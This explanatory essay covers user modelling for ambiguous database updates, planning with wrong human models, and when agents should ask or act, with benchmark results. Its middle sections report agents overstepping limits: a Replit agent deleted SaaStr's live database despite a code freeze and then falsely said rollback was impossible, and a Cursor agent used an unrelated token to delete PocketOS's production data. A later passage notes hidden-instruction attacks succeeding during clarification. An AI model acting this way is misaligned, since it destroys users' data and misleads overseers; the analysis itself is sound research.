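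Many users probably know more than they have said. A personnel manager may have known for years that Brown works in Sales in San Francisco, and has no reason to tell the computer. PIQUE's method works especially badly for such users, because the person who knows the most may get the smallest user model. Someone unfamiliar with the database asks several questions before changing anything, and each question adds to the user model, whereas an expert can type the request straight away, so PIQUE has to infer the view from the request alone.

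The harm depends on whether the missing knowledge affects the choice. If the personnel manager asks to change Smith's employee number to one that nobody has, only one action is sensible, whatever else the manager knows. Davidson and Kaplan's claim would be right if most requests were like that, but they report no figures showing how many are.

### When the user's view is out of date

PIQUE computes the user's list from the current data, but the user may be thinking of an earlier version. Davidson and Kaplan describe a question as creating a view that the user holds "at least until the next input". In a shared database, someone else can change the data before the next input.

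The wording of a request sometimes reveals the problem. A user who asks to change Brown's manager "from Jones to Baker" has named the old value, so the system can check whether Jones is still Brown's manager. If not, the user is working from an old list.

Other requests contain nothing false. For example, a user might list everyone's location and see Adams in San Diego and White in Los Angeles. The company then moves White's department, Marketing, to New York. The user hasn't heard about this and asks the system to move Adams from San Diego to Los Angeles so that he can work beside White.

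In Davidson and Kaplan's transcript, the same request transfers Adams to Marketing. Now no department is in Los Angeles, so PIQUE's only candidate is to move the whole Inventory department there, which it would do. The user wanted Adams and White in one office, but the company's records would then show Inventory in a city where the company has no other department.

The user does get a clue, because the new list shows White in New York. PIQUE could have given a clearer clue by comparing the current list with the one it last showed the user. It would then have to store its past answers as well as the method for computing them.

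### Effects outside the user's view

A perfect user model still can't protect things the user doesn't know about. Brown's transfer changes one name on the list of employees and managers, but a lot changes for Brown:

| | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Jones | Baker |
| Department | Sales | Marketing |
| Location | San Francisco | Los Angeles |
| Division | I | II |
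| Vice presidents | Lasker | Kline and Hannan |

A user who knew all this might have withdrawn the request, even though the user model is correct. PIQUE has inferred that the user is thinking only about employees and managers, and it has kept the rest of that list the same. But people can care about things that aren't in their picture of the system.

Counting changes outside the view wouldn't necessarily lead to a better choice. If Baker took over Sales, Brown would keep his job and his city, but Jones would no longer run any department. Whether that is worse than sending Brown to Los Angeles depends on the company and can't be determined from the schema.

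The effects may also matter most to people who aren't part of the conversation and didn't request the transfer. Division I goes from four employees to three, so Lasker, its vice president, loses a quarter of the staff. Anyone who keeps a list of people in the San Francisco office will find that Brown no longer works there.

Kaplan and Davidson aimed to update the database "with the minimal disruption of other views", but their method tracks only the view of the person typing. Many databases already store the definitions of the views that different departments use, and a program could check each candidate action against those as well. It would often find that every candidate disrupts somebody's view, and it would then need a rule for whose view should count for more.

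### Planning with the wrong human model

The planning methods that infer a user's expectations from a reward also depend on knowing what the user believes. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume the agent has the correct human model, and cite other research on how an agent might learn one. Their agent treats a state as allowed if any optimal policy in the human model visits it.

That inference can fail if the agent's model of the user is wrong. For example, a hospital robot might be able to reach a storeroom by an east corridor or a west corridor, where patients are sleeping. The user wants the robot to stay out of the west corridor and believes it is the longer route, so the user expects a reward for arriving quickly to be enough to keep the robot out.

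If the robot knows that the user believes the east corridor is shorter, it infers that every optimal policy in the user's model uses that corridor. It then adds the west corridor to its list of places that may be forbidden. But if the robot wrongly thinks the user believes the corridors are equally long, it infers that some optimal policies use the west corridor. It concludes that the user can't object to the west corridor and leaves it off the list.

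In symbols, let N(M) be the states that no optimal policy visits in model M, and let X be the states that the user has really forbidden. With the correct human model H, the method guarantees that

X ⊆ N(H).

The robot computes N(Ĥ), where Ĥ is its estimate of H. If the estimate is wrong, X may contain states that aren't in N(Ĥ). The robot asks only about states on its lists, so it will never ask about the west corridor, and the user will never have a chance to correct it.

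The same failure can happen when the robot is right about the user's map but wrong about what the user thinks the robot can do. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people may expect less of an agent than it can do, but they leave this possibility out. Suppose the user knows that the west corridor is shorter but doesn't expect the robot to find it. The best policy on the user's map goes through the west corridor, so the method again treats that corridor as allowed.

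The robot uses its own map to predict where each action leads, so an error in the map can send it into a corridor it is trying to avoid, even if its model of the user is correct.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's experiments don't show how serious these problems are, because their agent never worked with a bad estimate of the human model. A useful follow-up would add errors to the agent's copy of that model and count how many forbidden states disappear from the list.

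Tulli and colleagues' agent needs less information about the user because it works from a set of possible user models. But it can still miss something if the set leaves out the user's real model. For example, their tourist might expect to cross the river by ferry and look forward to the ride. If every model in the set has the tourist crossing by bridge, the agent will never consider the ferry.

They point out that the set can always include every possible transition function, which removes this risk. But for almost any place in the city, someone could imagine a map on which every route to the museum passes through it. Almost every place would then be a possible subgoal, and the agent might have to ask about many of them. A larger set therefore makes the user less likely to lose something they wanted, but it can take more of their time. The same trade-off applies when PIQUE estimates the user's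 view.

### How SaaStr lost its database

In two recent accidents, users were wrong about how a system worked, and the agents seem to have been wrong about it too. In July 2025, an AI agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an app on Replit, a platform where people create software by describing what they want. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and over 1,196 company profiles.

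The user was wrong about the system. SaaStr writes that it never thought the databases behind the app's different versions would be "the same single database". But Replit was using one database for both testing and live customer data, so work on the unfinished app could destroy real records.

The agent was also wrong about the system, at least after the deletion. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that restoring one was impossible, and he seems to have believed it at first. He then reported, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, that "the rollback did work". SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups, although The Stack found that the public quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes.

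It is less clear which error led to the deletion. The agent may have mistaken the live records for test data, which would be an error about the system's structure, or it may have recognized them as live and disregarded a clear instruction. Lemkin had declared a freeze, and Tom's Hardware quotes a directive for "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission."

SaaStr says the agent "panicked" when database queries came back empty, but that doesn't establish what the agent took the database to be. Its own explanations are weak evidence, since it was wrong about the rollback. NDTV reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a postmortem to find out "exactly what happened".

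Nothing in these accounts shows that the agent misjudged what Lemkin believed. The freeze was explicit, so the agent didn't need to infer it. A user model could still have helped. An agent that knew Lemkin's unfinished app shared a database with the live one, and noticed that he was treating them as separate, could have told him they weren't.

### How PocketOS lost its database

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes before they go live.

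When the agent ran into a credential problem, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held the live database and its backups. The latest backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old, and when car rental customers arrived the next morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

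Crane was wrong about what the token could do. He had created it to add and remove web domains, and says he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete live data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the token had the maximum possible access. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted to one environment. Abdelwahab says a narrower kind of token could be, but that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

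Crane was also wrong that the backups were gone, though he had good reason to think so. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made them look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway keeps separate copies in another location, and it recovered all of PocketOS's data after Crane published his account.

The agent may have been wrong about the structure of the system. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Abdelwahab similarly says that an agent's model of how staging and production differ is often wrong.

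The reply fits the facts, but it doesn't prove what led to the deletion. The agent wrote it afterward, in answer to a question that made clear something had gone wrong. A language model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason played any part. The agent's command log is better evidence of what it did, but not of what it expected.

If the agent expected to delete only test data, ranking its options by their side effects might not have saved the database, because the ranking would have relied on the agent's own prediction that the damage would be small. A rule against any deletion the user hadn't requested would have worked better, provided the agent followed it. Crane says the agent already had such instructions.

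### What the two accidents have in common

Neither accident resembles Adams's transfer. The two companies obviously knew they had live data, so even a basic user model would have counted its loss as a serious side effect. Neither user had asked for a deletion, so the agents weren't choosing between two ways to carry one out. Qu and colleagues cite both accidents as examples of agents going beyond what users have authorized, which is a better description.

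Mistakes like the one about Adams may still be happening. They are harder to notice because the system does what the user asked and the side effect falls on something the user isn't looking at. Adams would probably find out before the user did. Public reports of accidents are therefore a poor guide to how common these mistakes are.

Both hosting companies responded partly by changing their platforms to match what users had expected. Replit's documentation now describes separate databases for development and for published apps, which SaaStr had believed it was using. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but deletions requested directly by a program, as the agent's was, took effect immediately. Railway has now added the same delay to those. These changes protect users without requiring the system to work out what they believe.

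## When should the system ask, warn or refuse?

A system that may be wrong about what the user believes can ask before it acts. Questions take up the user's time, so a simple rule is to ask when the expected loss from acting on the best candidate interpretation is greater than the loss from interrupting the user.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the best candidate isn't what the user meant. A mistake would cost the user 10 minutes, and a question costs 1. The expected loss from acting is 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes, so the system should ask. In general, if p is the chance of a mistake, L the loss from one and c the cost of a question, the system should ask when

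pL > c.

With these costs, a question is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%. But the system has to estimate p and L, and an error in either can reverse the decision:

| | Chance of a mistake | Loss from a mistake | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates | 20% | 10 | 2 | Ask |
| The system is overconfident | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | Act |
| The system misses a side effect | 20% | 3 | 0.6 | Act |

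In the last two rows the system goes ahead, although the true expected loss is still 2. Adams's transfer is an extreme case because PIQUE's user model contained no locations. PIQUE would have estimated the loss from sending him to Los Angeles as zero, so asking would not have been worthwhile at any value of p.

The rule also assumes that the answer removes all the risk. If it removes only a fraction r, the system should ask when rpL > c. In the example, the answer has to remove more than half the risk for the question to be worth a minute of the user's time.

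### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a rule of this kind for LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment. It then acted, asked or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

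Horvitz doesn't give figures, but some invented losses show how the rule works. Let p now be the probability that the user wants the action:

| | Loss if the user wants it | Loss if the user doesn't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 4 | 0 | 4p |

The system should do nothing when p is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 90%, and act when it is above 90%. LookOut's threshold for acting should be higher when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted action bothers them more, and lower when they are in a hurry, because a missed chance to help matters more. Users could set the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

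Doing nothing is usually worse for the user in PIQUE, where it means refusing a request, than in LookOut, where it meant not offering help that nobody had requested. Refusing makes sense when every candidate interpretation would do more harm than leaving the request undone and no answer from the user could change that. For example, it makes sense to refuse to give Smith a number that belongs to Adams, because the database doesn't allow it whatever the user says.

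PIQUE warns the user when its best candidate has side effects, but carries out the change anyway. Such a warning is useful if the user can reverse the change. If not, the system has to warn the user before acting and let them stop the change, which makes the warning a question.

### Three times to ask

PIQUE asks the user when its ranking ends in a tie, as it did with the two vice presidents. A tie is a poor guide to whether a question is worthwhile, because it doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake could do. PIQUE would ask about two tied candidates even if both were nearly harmless, but it sends Brown to another city without asking because that candidate ranks first.

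In Keller's 1986 method, the system asks the database administrator the questions before anyone uses the view. It chooses each question based on the view's definition, the schema and the answers so far. Some questions settle what a request will mean, such as whether deleting a line should delete the record behind it. Others settle what is allowed, such as whether users may delete lines at all, or whether their requests may modify a particular table or add records to it. If the administrator didn't allow changes to the department table, the system could never make the edit that gave Smith and Pullum a new manager. It would have to reject any request that needed such an edit, and tell the user so.

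The administrator understands the tables, so the answers are more reliable. But the administrator gives them before seeing any request, and they apply to every user, whatever each one knows or expects. Keller therefore suggests that the system might still ask users to confirm side effects, especially those that add something to a view.

The third possible time to ask is just before an action with side effects, when the system has chosen a specific action and can describe it. In OverEager-Bench, the framework that asks before continuing had the lowest rate of unauthorized actions, though it also differed from the others in other ways.

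Frequent confirmation can slow the work. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested SABER, an earlier method that seeks the user's consent before each change, on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. SABER raised the share of completed tasks from 17.4% to 20.9%, but it also raised the average number of steps from 28.9 to 34.4. The main reason for confirmations is to prevent damage, which these figures don't measure.

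### Questions the user can answer

A question helps only if the user understands the options. "Should I edit the employee table or the department table?" would mean little to someone who has seen only a list of names, but that person could easily answer "Should only Brown report to Baker, or Smith and Pullum too?"

PIQUE asks the second kind of question, describing each option by its effect on the list, but this leaves out Los Angeles. A better question might be "This would move Brown to Marketing, in Los Angeles. Is that all right?" It introduces two things the user hasn't mentioned, which PIQUE's conservative policy is meant to avoid. But anyone who works for a company knows what departments and cities are, even without knowing that the database records them. The options can include things the user hasn't mentioned, as long as the user can understand them.

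Coding agents also ask questions that are too technical. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave agents incomplete descriptions of software problems and let them question a simulated user. DeepSeek-v2 started asking immediately, often about details of the code that a real user wouldn't know. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about the behavior the user expected. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about four questions per task and got nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder did with six.

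### Do agents ask when they need to?

Ambig-SWE used a language model to shorten 500 real reports by leaving out details. The simulated user had the full report. When agents had to ask questions, they solved up to 74% more problems than when they couldn't ask. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many as it did with the full reports.

In ordinary use, agents have to decide for themselves whether to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this by giving them either the full report or the shortened one. Neutral instructions said only that they could ask if anything was unclear, while strong instructions said that asking was critical to success:

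| Model | Needless questions, neutral | Missed questions, neutral | Needless questions, strong | Missed questions, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages measure how often an agent asked unnecessarily about a full report and how often it failed to ask about a shortened one. Strong encouragement to ask led Llama to ask about almost everything and had no effect on Qwen. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may be better at noticing missing information.

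An agent also has to judge whether a gap matters. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured this by removing one or two details from a task, running agents on it several times and comparing the results:

| Type of missing detail | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run fails |
| Divergent | Some runs succeed, and the end states differ |
| Benign | Every run reaches the same successful end state |

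Asking about a benign detail wastes the user's time. This test is more direct than judging from an instruction's wording, but it could miss cases like Brown's. Pu and colleagues discard a task if every run ends in the same unsuccessful state and a language model judges that the agents completed a different, valid task. If the user wanted Baker to take over Sales but every agent transferred Brown, the test might discard the request. The test also compares only what the task's checks cover, so if they covered just the list of employees and managers, Adams's transfer would look the same as giving Inventory to Baker.

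The next table shows results for 100 incomplete tasks that involve using outside tools. A model succeeded if it completed the task in at least one of three runs:

| Model | Runs in which it asked | Success without asking | Success when it could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

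With complete instructions, these models succeeded on 87–100% of the tasks, so asking recovered more than half of the success lost to incomplete instructions for all except Gemini 3 Flash. On a set of coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, and the chance to ask raised its success from 69% to 91%. But a language model that reviewed the questions found unnecessary ones in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked any. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs on the same tasks, and its success did not improve.

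The way the instructions describe the user also affects how often a model asks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the instructions described a user who was waiting to answer, and 124 when they described a busy user whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Asking improved its average score by 25.6 points with the first user and 16.7 with the second. This is roughly what the ask-or-act rule would produce if it gave more weight to the burden of answering a question.

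In the same research, vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions. They sometimes found it easier to notice that something was missing when the detail was left out completely.

### False assumptions and unhelpful answers

Some requests contain a false assumption rather than a missing value. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added both kinds of fault to tasks that models could already do. Agents could ask for a missing value, propose an alternative or request confirmation before a risky step. On operating-system and database tasks, agents took a risky action without first asking in over 70% of cases with a false assumption or a missing value.

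On those tasks, letting the agent ask questions raised success by an average of 19.8 percentage points when a value was missing, but by only about 8 when the user had assumed something false. One likely reason is that a missing value is obvious, whereas the agent has to discover a false assumption on its own before it can ask about it, because the user believes the assumption and won't point it out.

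Besides taking the user's time, asking questions made results worse on tasks where agents worked through other companies' services, whose inner workings they couldn't inspect. Success fell by about 25 points when the instruction was unclearly worded. After switching to conversation, some agents stopped following the strict format that the services required. Others mistook technical errors for unclear requests and gave up.

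The user's answer may not help much either. When Bao and colleagues simulated users with different temperaments, agents succeeded in about 57% of cases with users who avoided giving details and 67% with users who answered logically and precisely. Asking can also make an agent more vulnerable to malicious input. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) found that hidden instructions succeeded against OpenAI's o3 in 34.0% of cases when it was seeking clarification, up from 1.8% in normal operation.

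### Ask the user or check the system?

The system can answer many questions without asking the user. In a sample of 19,022 steps from simulated customer service, Li and colleagues found that 89.1% of the missing information, such as whether a flight had seats, was in the system. The user had to supply the other 10.9%.

Their method tries to tell the two apart. The agent writes several interpretations of what the user wants and estimates, for each interpretation k, the probabilities pₖ of its possible next actions. Write p̄ for the average of these probabilities, and H for entropy, which measures how uncertain the choice of action is. The total uncertainty splits into two parts:

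H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average H(pₖ)] + average H(pₖ).

The part in brackets measures how much the interpretations disagree. If it is large, the agent asks the user. The last part measures how unsure the agent remains even when it assumes a particular interpretation. If only that part is large, the agent checks the system. If both are small, the agent acts.

Suppose the request about Brown could mean either that only Brown should change manager, which leads to a transfer, or that Baker should take over Sales. Each interpretation leads to one definite action, so all the uncertainty (one bit, if the two are equally likely) comes from disagreement between the interpretations, and the agent asks.

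Now suppose that both interpretations have Brown joining Baker's department, but the agent hasn't looked up whether Baker runs Marketing or Inventory. The total is again one bit, but the interpretations agree, so the agent checks the department table. The agent settles any disagreement about the user's aim first, because that aim may determine which facts it needs to check.

This method completed 28.2% of tasks, compared with 23.6% for the best earlier method and 17.4% for an agent without such help. It also took the fewest steps, 21.3 on average. A version that could only ask the user completed 25.2%, and one that could only check the system completed 22.9%. The figures are low partly because a small model ran the agent. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the completion rate rose from 37.1% to 48.2%.

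The method still depends on which interpretations the agent thinks of. If none of them has Adams staying in San Diego, they will all include the transfer and the agent won't ask. Checking the system can also correct a mistaken belief that the user and the agent share. Before deleting the storage volume at PocketOS, the agent could have checked whether the live system used it.

### Previews and undo

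A preview lets the user correct the system without answering an abstract question. LookOut opened an appointment with its guesses filled in, and the user could edit them before saving. If it couldn't determine the day, it showed the most relevant week instead of guessing. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a system is uncertain, partly because this reduces the effort of undoing mistakes.

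People may also find it easier to say what they want after seeing a result. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers reworded a question after reading an AI agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final question contained information missing from the first. The agents often missed such gaps, and often went ahead without asking even when they noticed them. With these gaps, their reports met the researchers' needs less well but cited evidence about as accurately, so checking the citations would not have revealed the problem.

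For Adams, a preview of the list would show Baker in place of Fisher, as the user asked. A preview of every affected record would also show San Diego changing to Los Angeles, even though PIQUE's user model didn't include the user's interest in the city. This makes previews a useful safeguard against a wrong user model, because users compare the change with their own expectations. But a preview can't show effects missing from the schema, such as Brown's office door failing to open, and users may not read one that lists several hundred changes.

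Undo works differently, by reducing the loss from a mistake. In the first example, suppose that reversing the action takes half a minute and the user always notices a mistake in time. The expected loss from acting falls from 2 to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the system should go ahead without asking. If the user notices only half the mistakes, the expected loss is

0.2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.05,

and asking is slightly better again. Undo therefore helps least with side effects that the user can't see, unless the system also reports them.

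Holding a complement constant lets users undo changes to the data, but not effects outside the data. An agent can delay a deletion, as Railway now does, but it can't take back an email that someone has read. The system therefore has to ask for confirmation before it takes an action whose effects can't be undone.

### What OpenAI's rules say about side effects

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the Model Spec. The October 2025 version tells models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). It also lists controlling side effects as a way to reduce the harm from mistakes.

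OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes guidance on side effects under which a model should minimize irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal, avoid bad surprises and favor reversible approaches. The model should balance these aims against finishing the task quickly and effectively.

These considerations go beyond PIQUE's ranking, which ignores whether the user can undo a change. Avoiding bad surprises is closest to PIQUE's aim, and it requires knowing what the user expects. The list gives no thresholds or order of priority, so it doesn't settle whether a model should ask before taking a reversible action that would surprise the user, such as transferring Brown.

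Two later updates deal with what the user believes and wants. According to *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI clarified in August how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organized around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and a new subsection explains how to use conversations and memories to understand what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and called the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

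The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and is usually up to three months ahead of their actual behavior. OpenAI says its released models don't yet follow it fully, partly because training can't cover every situation and models can learn the wrong lesson from it.
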